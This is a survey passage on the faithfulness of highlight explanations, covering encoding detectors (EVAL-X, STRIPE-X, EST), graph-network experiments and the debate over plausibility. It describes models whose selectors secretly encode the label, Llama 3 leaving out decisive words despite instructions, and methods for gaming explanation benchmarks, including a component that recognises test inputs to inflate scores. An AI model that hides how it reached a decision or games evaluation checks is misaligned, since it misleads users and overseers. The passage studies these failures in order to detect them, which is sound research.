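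In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation passes both tests perfectly. When c is 1, the selector shows a, and removing a leaves b and c. The label does not depend on b in this case, and c alone does not help predict it. The same reasoning applies when c is 0. The new model can only guess, so the explanation gets the best possible score even though it hides c.

Puli and colleagues call the second test FRESH, citing Jain and colleagues, but it is not the training method of that name. The training method fits a classifier to the highlighted snippets, whereas the removal test uses everything except them, so the proof does not show that models trained with FRESH are encoding. Training a classifier on the snippets would not detect the encoding in this example either, because the visible bit always applies and the classifier would learn to treat it as 90% reliable.

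EVAL-X with the logarithmic score is a weak detector. An explanation gets the best score only if the evaluator predicts as well from the visible values as from the entire input. The selection then adds no information, so the explanation cannot be encoding. In the three-bit example, the best score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33, which an explanation gets by showing both c and the bit that applies.

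But this explanation needs two bits. If an explanation may show only one, the highest possible score is −0.44, which the encoding explanation achieves. Always showing c scores lower, as does always showing a, which scores −0.61. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector. This matters because developers almost always limit the length of highlights, and a limit can prevent every explanation that hides nothing from achieving the best score.

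### STRIPE-X

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

ENCODE-METER is the mutual information from the three-bit example, averaged over all the highlights the selector produces. It is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty.

The table gives the exact scores for four explanations of the three bits, with α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used in their experiments. For the removal tests, the score is the new model's average loss, which can be at most 0.69. Higher is better in every column.

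| The explanation shows | Encoding? | Removal tests | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit that applies | No | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that applies | Yes | 0.69 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | 0.51 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A non-encoding explanation cannot score below the value for guessing from the label frequencies, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. A lower STRIPE-X score therefore indicates encoding. In this example, any α above about 2.5 would bring the encoding explanation's score below that value.

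The weight α must be larger when the encoding is weaker. The proof shows that a large enough α exists for any given pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, but it does not provide a single value that works for all pairs. Such a value must exist if the number of possible inputs is finite, but nobody could calculate it for ordinary text.

Strong detection also ranks explanations in a way many users would not want. STRIPE-X ranks an explanation that always shows c, which is worthless by itself, above one that shows the bit the label follows. The second would be more useful to a user who wants to dispute a decision, provided they knew it left something out. STRIPE-X is therefore better suited to flagging problems with highlights than to choosing between them.

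Both parts of the score have to be estimated on real data. For ENCODE-METER, Puli and colleagues train a second model to predict the selector's mask from the visible values, once with the label and once without it. A larger change in the prediction when the label is included indicates stronger encoding.

The images used to test the method have four patches. The two on the left show a colour, and the two on the right each show a cat or a dog. The label indicates whether the upper animal is a dog if the colour is blue, and whether the lower animal is a dog if the colour is red.

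| Explanation | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that applies | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below −0.69, while ROAR scored two of them as high as the best explanation. A selector trained with REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent encoding, selected the same inputs as the marginal explanation on every image.

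The penalty on the marginal explanation was smaller than it should have been. If cats and dogs are equally common, a visible dog makes the label "dog" 75% likely. Knowing that the selector chose the dog raises this to 100%, while knowing that it would have shown the other animal lowers it to 50%. The exact dependence is about 0.22 in natural logarithms, but the reported scores imply only (0.87 − 0.41) / 20 ≈ 0.02, about a tenth of that. The shortfall is probably due in part to the networks' failure to recognise every animal. The high α compensated for the underestimate here, but it also magnifies overestimates, and the best explanation lost 0.04 points to a penalty that should have been zero.

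### Llama 3 leaves out the second sentence

Encoding can occur without a selector trained together with a predictor. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model that predicts as well as possible, and show that its most heavily weighted position is an encoding explanation. They also looked for encoding in explanations by the language model Llama 3.

They generated 10,000 two-sentence reviews. The first sentence always had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. The second, either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", determined which adjective described the movie. They explained this to Llama 3 in the prompt with two worked examples, then asked it for the sentiment and the words that explained it.

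For the measurement, they kept the 8,136 reviews with one of the five most common selections and used 1,017 of them as a test set. Two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a much smaller language model, served as the evaluator and as the model that guesses the selection. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

This is far below −0.69. In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the movie "hollow". Llama 3 selected "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and "resplendent" when it ended with the instruction to reverse the adjectives. The second sentence influenced the selection, but a reader who saw only the adjective would not know this. The same omission could mislead a smaller model that developers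 train on such explanations.

The prompt may have encouraged the omission. Llama 3 had to select as few words as possible but also include all the words it had looked at, and these instructions conflict in these reviews. The reviews were artificial, built around a single control-flow sentence. The experiment shows that a language model can leave out decisive words despite an instruction to include them, but not how often this happens with ordinary text. Llama 3 also read the whole review before answering, so the result concerns what the selection depended on, not what information reached a separate predictor.

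### Encoded highlights that score well

Anyone who knows how EVAL-X works can produce highlights that do well on it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this for film reviews from the Movies dataset:

1. Count how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs in positive and in negative training reviews.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the full review to get a label.
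3. Highlight the tokens in the review that most favour this label over the other one.

The highlighting step uses only the classifier's answer, so the highlight cannot show how the classifier reached it. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, while the evaluator's accuracy from the highlights alone was 61.5% with one token, 83.7% with 10 tokens and 92.4% with 100. Jethani and colleagues had suggested looking for a sharp drop in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean more than 10%. By that standard, the test does not detect this problem in highlights of 10 tokens or more. However, Hsia and colleagues chose the cut-off themselves, and the result at 10 tokens varied by about five percentage points between evaluators trained with different random seeds.

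EVAL-X was right about these words. It measures whether the visible words predict the label, and ten of the most positive words in a review do predict a positive label, whether or not the classifier relied on them. The result also doesn't contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues, which concerns the logarithmic score and explanations that can reach its maximum. Hsia and colleagues instead used accuracy and AUROC, as Jethani and colleagues had done, and limited the length of the highlights.

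Hsia and colleagues' second method exploits the evaluator's mistakes. Someone with access to the evaluator can try the tokens of a review one at a time until one makes it output the desired label. Without that access, they trained four similar evaluators and had them vote on which tokens to show. With 50 tokens, the real evaluator was right 83.0% of the time, which again passed their cut-off.

Puli and colleagues give an extreme example of the same weakness. In their example, an evaluator wrongly treats one meaningless feature as proof of label 1 and another as proof of label 0. A selector that shows the first for label 1 and the second for label 0 gets a perfect score without showing any evidence for the label. STRIPE-X uses the same kind of evaluator, so its estimates can fail for the same reason. An inspector should keep the evaluator secret from whoever trains the selector, and preferably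 use several evaluators.

Hsia and colleagues also manipulated the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests without changing any highlights. They added a component that detects whether an input is a complete review, a highlight, or a review with its highlight removed. Complete reviews go to the original classifier. The system assigns full confidence to the label when the input is a highlight, and none when it is a review without its highlight. On Movies, the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. That of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without manipulation. The system's F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. Developers are unlikely to build such a detector by accident, but the experiment shows that a high score on these tests does not prove that an explanation is good when the developer has optimised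 for the score.

### Predictors built from explanations

A more recent proposal also judges explanations by how well they predict, which raises the question of whether encoding can inflate its scores too. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that an accurate account of what each feature does in a model should contain enough information to reproduce the model's output. Their method is for tables of data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. For feature attributions such as SHAP and LIME, it works as follows:

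1. Compute the attributions for a sample of training rows.
2. For each feature, group the rows by the feature's value and average its attributions within each group. This gives a curve that shows the typical effect of each value.
3. For a new row, read each curve at the row's own value and add up the readings, plus a constant.
4. Compare the results with the model's actual predictions on rows held back for testing.

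The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictor reproduces. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the score fell to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average.

The encoding objection does not apply to this metric in its original form. With EVAL-X or a select-predict model, the selector takes the full text as input, so its selection can encode that text's label. This metric involves no explanation computed for the test row. The rebuilt predictor uses only curves averaged over other rows and the test row's own values, so no choice of features for that row can encode its label.

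Selbæk and Hammer also reject a construction that predicts a new row by averaging the attribution totals of similar training rows, because those totals reveal the model's predictions. A row's SHAP attributions always add up to the model's prediction for that row minus the average prediction. The construction would therefore copy the predictions for similar rows, and invented attributions with the same totals would score just as well.

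The metric still cannot detect the omission that makes marginal encoding misleading. Suppose a model returns the exact label probabilities in the three-bit example, which are always 0.9 or 0.1. Written as attributions, the encoding explanation gives the bit that applies the full difference from the average, +0.4 or −0.4, and gives the other two bits zero. Since a applies in half of the cases, its curve averages to +0.2 when a is 1 and −0.2 when a is 0. The curve for b is the same, and c's is flat.

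The rebuilt predictor is exactly right when a and b are equal. When they differ, it outputs 0.5, although the true output is 0.9 or 0.1. Its R² is 0.5, and no method that adds up one curve per feature could do better, so hiding c doesn't lower the score. SHAP gives c credit in individual cases, but the positive and negative credits cancel in the average, so it produces the same curves and the same score.

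Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their metric cannot reward an explanation for showing how features interact. They suggest adding curves for pairs of features, which could capture how c determines the effect of a and b, but the number of pairs grows quickly and most pairs have almost no effect.

A simple way to put a text into a table is to give each word a column that records whether it is present. Each column then has only two possible values, so a curve over it is just a pair of points. Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets with more than 60% two-valued columns because such data cannot distinguish between explanation methods based on curves. Their metric would therefore need a different representation of text before it could judge a highlight.

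## Testing faithfulness metrics on explanations known to be irrelevant

Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations that are known to be bad. Trained models rarely provide them, because nobody knows for sure what such a model relied on. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) therefore produced irrelevant explanations on purpose and counted how many each metric rejected. They also proposed their own metric and found similar explanations in models that nobody had manipulated.

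Their models classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A molecule, for example, is a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) processes such data by updating each node's vector with information from its neighbours. A self-explainable GNN first selects a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and edges, and then predicts the label from that subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues write this as

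f(G) = g(e(G))

where G is the input graph, e is the component that selects the subgraph and g is the component that predicts from it. This is the select-predict design, with e as the selector and g as the predictor. The selected subgraph R = e(G) corresponds to the highlighted text. Sentences fit the same format if each word is a node.

### A green node for one label, a violet node for the other

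Suppose every graph contains some red and some blue nodes, and the label is 1 if the blue nodes outnumber the red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains exactly one green and one violet node, connected to nothing. Since these two nodes are the same in every graph, they say nothing about the label. Yet Azzolin and colleagues describe a model that marks only these nodes and is always right:

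- The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It marks the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise.
- The predictor outputs 1 if it receives the violet node, 0 if it receives the green node, and a probability of 0.5 for anything else.

For a graph with three red and two blue nodes, the selector marks the green node and the predictor outputs 0. If two blue nodes are added, the selector marks the violet node instead and the output becomes 1, although neither the green nor the violet node has changed. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate because they encode the label but have nothing to do with how the model inferred it.

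Theorem 1 in their paper shows that training can reward such a model as highly as any other. The theorem requires an anchor set, which contains one node for each class, all of them present in every graph. Here, the green and violet nodes form an anchor set. There are three further assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the correct label.
- The selector gives each node either full weight or a fixed baseline weight, and nothing in between.
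- The selector marks at least one node.

Under these conditions, a model can mark the anchor node assigned to the correct label, read the label off that node, and achieve the lowest possible expected training loss. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN).

The proof is shortest for SMGNN, which comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. For a graph with n nodes, the loss has three parts:

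prediction error + (λ₁ / n) × (sum of the node weights) + a term that is zero if every weight is 0 or 1

The model in the example makes no errors and gives one node a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so its loss is λ₁ / n. Only an empty explanation would have a lower loss, and the assumptions exclude it. An explanation that guaranteed the label would usually have a higher loss. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, the selector would have to mark 20 red nodes to show that the blue nodes cannot outnumber them, and the penalty would be 20 times as high.

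Jethani and colleagues' lemma about selecting a single feature is similar, but there the feature's position encodes the label. The nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so the selector instead needs nodes that the predictor can recognise in every graph. A second theorem by Azzolin and colleagues relaxes this requirement by letting the code also consist of irrelevant subgraphs that occur in only some graphs, as long as every graph contains one assigned to its label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the real explanation, marking them instead gives an equal or lower loss.

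Theorem 1 shows that a degenerate model is among the best solutions, but not that training will find it. It also implies that explanations can differ arbitrarily between equally good models. Swapping the roles of green and violet gives another perfect model, so two models trained on the same data could mark the same node for opposite labels.

### How many known failures each metric rejects

For their benchmark, Azzolin and colleagues trained models of three designs (GSAT, SMGNN, and DIR, which marks a fixed share of the nodes) to predict accurately while giving preassigned explanations irrelevant to the task. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with ordinary training, and it sometimes rose.

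Besides the coloured nodes, the tests used three real datasets. In the first, each graph represents an image of a handwritten digit, with small patches of the image as nodes, and the irrelevant explanations were patches of background. The second contains molecules that may cause mutations, and the explanations were carbon or hydrogen atoms, which by themselves are weak evidence of whether a molecule does so. The third, SST2P, contains sentences from film reviews, each with exactly one comma and one full stop, and the explanations were these punctuation marks.

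The rejection ratio is the share of explanations that a metric rejects. Metrics of sufficiency change the part of the graph outside the explanation, and they reject the explanation if any permitted change alters the output. If I is the set of changed graphs that a metric allows, its rejection ratio is the average over all tested graphs G of

max over G′ in I of 1[g(e(G)) ≠ g(e(G′))]

The expression in brackets is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they don't, so a single change that alters the output is enough to reject the explanation. Necessity metrics change the explanation itself and reject it if any change leaves the output unchanged. Each metric was allowed up to 50 changes per graph, and an output close to 50% also counted as altered.

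The table gives the results for SMGNN, in percent. Because every explanation is irrelevant, higher is better.

| Metric | What it changes | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12 | 88 | 59 | 8 |
| RFid− | Deletes random edges outside it | 0 | 99 | 72 | 4 |
| Suf | Replaces everything outside it with part of another graph that has the same label | 0 | 99 | 99 | 14 |
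| Fid+ | Deletes the explanation | 20 | 58 | 5 | 44 |
| EST (new) | Deletes random nodes and edges outside it | 48 | 100 | 96 | 54 |

The example with three red and two blue nodes shows why the older metrics so often fail to reject irrelevant explanations. The selector marks the green node. Fid− deletes everything else, which leaves no red or blue nodes. A tie counts as label 0, so the selector marks green again, the output stays 0 and the explanation passes. RFid− deletes only edges, which doesn't affect the count. Suf brings in red and blue nodes from another graph with label 0, so the blue nodes still don't outnumber the red. Fid+ deletes the green node, which changes the predictor's output to 0.5, so the explanation also passes as necessary. Requiring an explanation to pass both Fid− and Fid+ wouldn't help in this case.

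Azzolin and colleagues also checked how often the metrics reject good explanations. They trained models on the coloured nodes and the digits to mark everything relevant to the label. Suf, despite its 99% on digits and molecules, rejected between 35% and 93% of these explanations, depending on the model and dataset. EST rejected between 1% and 7%, and Fid− rejected 1% in five of six cases and 22% in the sixth.

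EST's advantage also depends on the model. For DIR on SST2P, EST rejected 49% of the explanations and Fid− rejected 50%. For SMGNN on the same sentences, EST rejected 54% and Fid− only 8%, but this gap is harder to interpret. The test sentences are much shorter than the training sentences, and on some of them SMGNN gave small weights to words as well as punctuation, so its predictor did not depend strictly on the comma and the full stop.

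In another experiment, the models marked the digit in each image, as a person would, but they also relied on two coloured corner patches that indicated the label. When Azzolin and colleagues gave these patches the colour of another class, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations, while Fid− and EST each rejected 50.7%. These explanations would have scored almost perfectly on agreement with human markings.

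### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST stands for Extension Sufficiency Test. It looks at every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and is itself part of the input graph G, and takes the largest change in the model's output:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′)))

Here d measures the difference between two outputs. A value of zero means that no deletion outside the explanation changes the output. Since the number of possible deletions doubles with every hidden node, Azzolin and colleagues test a random sample:

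1. Keep every node in the explanation, and keep each of the other nodes with a probability of 50%.
2. Among the remaining nodes, keep every edge that belongs to the explanation, and keep each of the other edges with a probability of 50%.
3. Run the selector and the predictor on the reduced graph, and record how much the output changes.
4. Repeat this up to a fixed number of times, called the budget, and report the largest change.

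The selector has to run again in step 3, because the degenerate model would pass every time if the marks stayed fixed. When the selector runs again, deleting two of the three red nodes is enough to expose the model, because the two blue nodes then outnumber the remaining red one.

Applied to text, EST is like editing the words outside a highlight, except that it can only delete them. It could delete "Iran" from the film review but not change it to "Hawaii", so it checks only part of whole-system sufficiency. But because it tries many partial deletions, it can detect influences that cancel out when all the hidden words are deleted at once. The test by Camburu and colleagues misses these influences.

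EST is also stricter than the standard that some of these models satisfy in theory. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) showed that, under ideal conditions, the training objectives of several self-explainable GNNs favour the smallest subgraph that, when given to the model alone, gets the same label as the complete graph. One condition is that the predictor would classify every complete graph correctly. The predictor in the green-and-violet example does not meet this condition, so the result does not cover such codes.

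Even without codes, the smallest subgraph can be uninformative. Consider three nodes that are all connected to each other, and two different rules:

- The label is 1 if the graph has at least one edge.
- The label is 1 if every node has an edge.

Both rules give label 1 to the triangle and to a single edge with its two end nodes. Neither gives it to anything smaller, so the smallest explanation is the same for both. If EST restores the third node without its edges, the first rule still gives 1, but the second gives 0. EST would therefore accept the single edge as an explanation under the first rule and reject it under the second.

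### Irrelevant explanations after ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three designs without specifying what they should mark, but chose settings that encourage short explanations. On SST2P, they reduced the share of nodes that DIR marks from 60% to 10%, and accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 82.5%. All figures in the table are percentages. For the coloured nodes, the last column describes a single training run.

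| Data | Design | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | What the model marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | Violet for label 0, one blue node for label 1 |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet for label 0, nothing for label 1 |
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | One red node for label 0, one blue node for label 1 |
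| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit and some background |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation and stop words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |

On SST2P, the three designs were almost equally accurate, but their explanations had little in common. SMGNN marked words such as "worst", "tragic" and "preachy". DIR generally marked the comma and the full stop in negative sentences, for example in "the plot is nothing but boilerplate clichés from start to finish". In positive sentences, it often marked stop words (common words with little meaning of their own), such as "and", "by" and "it".

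The negative sentences are the better evidence that DIR encoded the label. The word vectors in this dataset come from a language model that processes the whole sentence, so even the vector for "it" may contain some sentiment. But Azzolin and colleagues gave the comma and the full stop vectors that don't change between sentences. If the predictor receives only these two symbols and still outputs the right label, the information must come from the selector, through its choice of symbols or the weights it gives them.

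Some of the other results are weaker evidence of codes. In GSAT, unmarked nodes keep a baseline weight, which was 0.3 for the coloured nodes and 0.7 for the other datasets. The network multiplies each node's vector by its weight, so the unmarked nodes still reach the predictor. GSAT's explanations therefore don't meet the only-input definition, and its predictor could have counted the red and blue nodes itself. For SMGNN on the digits, the weights were sometimes so low that no node passed the cut-off for display, so the researchers rescaled them to make the highest weight 1. The marked background shows which patches had the highest weights, but the predictor may have received information from many others.

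The run in which SMGNN marked nothing for label 1 resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's case of a class chosen by default. GSAT's single red or blue node is deceptive in another way, because a red node looks like a sensible reason for label 0, but the label depends on how many nodes of each colour there are. In the GSAT run, Fid− rejected 0.9% of the explanations and EST rejected 58.7%.

### False alarms, padding and the search budget

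Like other deletion tests, EST may reject faithful explanations because the reduced graphs are unlike the training data. Using the largest change makes such false alarms more likely, since a single erratic output in 50 can cause one. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than missing an unfaithful explanation. The false-alarm rates of 1% to 7% come only from the coloured nodes and the digits, where the researchers knew which parts were relevant. The rate could be much higher for sentences with half their words missing.

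*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) proposes a similar score, which also checks whether the predicted class stays the same across sampled subgraphs that contain the explanation. The samples come from random edits intended to reduce the problem of unnatural inputs.

EST also passes explanations that contain everything relevant along with much that is irrelevant, as it did on SST2P when GSAT marked the whole sentence. An inspector should therefore check the length of the explanations as well as the rejection ratio.

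Whether an explanation passes also depends on the budget. In the graph with three red and two blue nodes, the blue nodes outnumber the red ones in 3 of 16 random reductions, so 50 attempts will almost certainly reveal the problem. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, they do so in only about 1.4 of every million, and 50 attempts will almost certainly miss it. Such misses probably largely explain why EST rejected only about half of the irrelevant explanations for coloured nodes. When Azzolin and colleagues raised the budget for GSAT on this dataset, the rejection ratio rose steadily to about 65%.

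EST requires no second model, unlike EVAL-X and STRIPE-X. Azzolin and colleagues argue that training an evaluator on random masks would be impractical for a counting task, because hiding nodes can change which colour is more common and so contradict the original label. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the evaluator is meant to learn how likely each label is when part of the graph is hidden.

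### Faithful to the predictor or to the whole model

Azzolin and colleagues call degenerate explanations "unambiguously unfaithful". But the green node in their example is a faithful explanation by the only-input definition, because the predictor provably received nothing else.

In an appendix, Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the marked nodes matter to the predictor and that removing them changes its output. They conclude that necessity metrics are unsuitable for detecting degenerate explanations.

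The disagreement is about which part of the system to explain. Receiving the green node fully explains why the predictor output 0. But the model as a whole labeled the graph 0 because the blue nodes did not outnumber the red ones, and the green node was irrelevant to that.

Azzolin and colleagues argue that a model relying only on nodes that occur in every graph could not predict the label, so an accurate model must have used something the explanation omits. This is true of the selector and predictor together. The predictor alone did rely only on the green node, but it could predict the label this way only because the selector had already computed it.

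A defender of the only-input definition can reply that it doesn't claim the highlight is a sufficient explanation of the whole system. This may satisfy a developer who is debugging the predictor, but a person affected by the decision has no reason to treat the selector as separate from the model.

Even people who agree to judge the whole model could disagree about what "faithful" means. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) define a faithful explanation as both sufficient and necessary. In the triangle example, a graph gets label 1 if it has at least one edge. Marking one edge is sufficient, but changing that edge never alters the label because the other two remain. Its necessity is therefore zero, which makes its faithfulness zero under this definition. Only an explanation that marks all three edges would score above zero, whereas EST accepts the single edge.

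## Judging whether people can use a faithful highlight

The definitions and metrics so far don't cover what a reader believes after seeing a highlight. Someone who sees "great" and "love" highlighted in a film review has to guess what the highlighting means, and then acts on that guess. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims a reader might attach to a highlight, and consider which a select-predict model can guarantee.

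### Eight claims about the marked words

Six of the claims are reasonable expectations, and they fall into two readings. In the summary reading, the marked words are a shortened version of the text, made before the model decides and containing everything it needs to decide. In the evidence reading, the model decides first, possibly using the whole text, and the marked words support that decision. The other two claims describe failures that readers are unlikely to expect.

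| Claim about the marked words | Reading | Guaranteed for the predictor alone? | Guaranteed for the whole model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | Evidence | No | No |
| The model selected them after deciding | Evidence | No | No |
| They are sufficient for the decision | Both | Yes | No |
| The model selected them irrespective of the decision | Summary | No | No |
| The model selected them before deciding | Summary | Yes | No |
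| They include all the information behind the decision | Summary | Yes | No |
| The pattern of marks alone is enough for the predictor | Neither | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| They explain nothing | Neither | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a select-predict model guarantees none of the six reasonable claims, and the last column is based on their argument. But they do not consider the predictor separately. If the model passes the code inspection, three of the claims hold for the predictor. The marked words and their positions are sufficient for its output, include everything it used, and reach it before it makes a prediction.

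Readers usually want to know about the whole model, where all three claims can fail. If "Iran" led the selector to a negative label but the selector passed only "disappointed" to the predictor, the selection came after a decision and left out the information behind it. "Disappointed" is also not sufficient, because the label changes when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran".

The marked words may not support the decision, even when they are the predictor's only input. In a Trojan explanation Zheng and colleagues constructed, the selector marks "This" to signal a positive review. The word leads the predictor to the label, but no reader would call it a reason to like the film. The selector also doesn't choose words independently of the decision, because training rewards it for choosing words that lead to the correct label.

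No design could satisfy all six claims, because a model cannot select the same words both before and after deciding. Developers therefore have to choose a reading, and researchers disagree about which. Zheng and colleagues want the model to select words before it predicts. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the model predict from the full text first and then select evidence. For a heat map with a cut-off, they consider only a weak version of the evidence reading, in which the marked words support an earlier decision but need not be sufficient for it.

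### What users can do with the guarantee

The distributor of the Iranian film might dispute the negative label by objecting that the model ignored the word "Interesting". This assumes that unhighlighted words played no part, which is certain only for the predictor. The selector read "Interesting" and may have weighed it against "Iran".

The distributor might instead object that "disappointed" is too weak a reason for a negative label. This objection is better supported because the predictor provably received only that word, but nobody will learn about "Iran" even if the objection succeeds.

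The guarantee is most useful for debugging. A developer can run the predictor separately on the highlighted text, change one word at a time and see how the prediction changes. These tests can show that the predictor produced a bad prediction from the words it received. But they can't rule out that the selector had already determined the answer before choosing those words, so the developer also has to edit the rest of the text and run the whole model.

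Faithful highlights help least when a model gives advice, because the user doesn't know the answer and cannot run experiments. A doctor who sees one marked sentence in a patient's notes may skip the rest if she takes it as a summary. Taking it as evidence is safer, because she then knows that the notes may also contain reasons for the opposite conclusion. But a select-predict model doesn't guarantee that the sentence is good evidence. It guarantees only that the final component received nothing but that sentence, which hardly helps her treat the patient.

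### When parts don't do what their names suggest

Jacovi and Goldberg compare this problem to one with neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016. Such a network builds a plan from small neural components and applies it to the data. Researchers considered the plan a faithful explanation because it describes exactly which components run. But Subramanian and colleagues (2020) called these plans unfaithful when a component's behaviour did not match its name.

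Suppose a network answers the question "How many black dogs are in the picture?" with three components named "find dogs", "keep the black ones" and "count". During training, "find dogs" learns to find only black dogs, and "keep the black ones" learns to pass everything through. The count is correct and the components run in the stated order, but the names mislead readers about what the first two components do. A developer who reused "find dogs" for a question about brown dogs would get the wrong answer.

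The names "selector" and "predictor" also create expectations about what each part does. A selector that has already determined the label is doing the predictor's job, even though the diagram of the model is still correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain the mismatch with two concepts from social science. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to an action. Social attribution adds an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty." People readily attribute intentions. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel (1944), participants described moving shapes in terms of emotions and intentions. Users of a translation program that always chooses the masculine form for "doctor" may likewise conclude that it believes all doctors are men, even though it has no system of beliefs.

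In these terms, an explanation is faithful if its causal attribution is accurate. Aligned faithfulness also requires the model to behave in line with the intention people attribute to it. A Trojan explanation is faithful but misaligned, because the reader expects the selector to pick out meaningful words, but it encodes the answer instead.

Developers control a model's steps but not how people interpret them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want developers to start with what readers expect and restrict each step to fit it. They see some existing practices as informal attempts at this. Lei and colleagues asked for short, coherent selections, and Jain and colleagues matched the length of human markings. These practices make highlights resemble what a person would mark, but they don't prevent a hidden decision.

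Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence, which is information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which gives that information a meaning. For a highlight, the evidence is the mask, which has no meaning by itself. One could interpret a mask over "great" and "love" as showing that the predictor received only these two words, or that these two words are why the model called the review positive. The first interpretation can be provably true of a model even when the second is false. Rizzo and colleagues conclude that aligned faithfulness is a property of the interpretation only.

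They also suggest a score for the faithfulness of a whole explanation:

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

The sum runs over the model's steps. For step i, εᵢ is how much of the step the evidence bears on, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes the step. If the selector and predictor each have a weight of 0.5, an interpretation that is exactly right about the predictor and completely wrong about the selector would score 0.5. Rizzo and colleagues leave open how to measure φᵢ, so the formula is mainly a reminder that being accurate about one step does not make an interpretation accurate about the others.

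### Understanding or persuasion

Jacovi and Goldberg strongly disagree that training models to produce plausible highlights is the solution if readers misunderstand Trojan explanations because they look strange. They start from Miller's (2019) survey of the social sciences, which describes how people use explanations to improve their own understanding, to check or correct someone else's, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. Whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, but a user who wants to understand a decision does not want to be persuaded of it, even when it is correct.

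Training for plausibility therefore optimizes for a goal the user doesn't share. In a made-up example, a model labels 100 reviews, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts a label whenever the highlight looks convincing.

| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Share of accepted labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for plausibility | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 93% |
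| After training for plausibility | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |

After the extra training, every highlight looks convincing, so users lose the useful warning that an odd highlight used to give and would do just as well to ignore them all. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users who can follow a model's steps will judge for themselves whether the steps are sensible, so the model should not make that judgment for them.

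The example assumes that the extra training improves only the highlights, but training on human markings could also improve the decisions. If it leads the model to rely on statements about the film instead of the word "Iran", some wrong labels become correct, and the highlights look better because the model is using better evidence. The argument is therefore strongest for models that can base their decisions on some words and highlight others, as a dominant selector does.

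Rizzo and colleagues view plausibility more favourably, as desirable though not indispensable alongside faithfulness, particularly in medicine, where people have to understand an explanation before they can act on it. The disagreement is partly over what the word means. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it is convincing, while Rizzo and colleagues call it plausible if it fits the user's understanding of how the model works, which depends partly on how clear, informative and complete the presentation is. Making a faithful highlight easier to read does not conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

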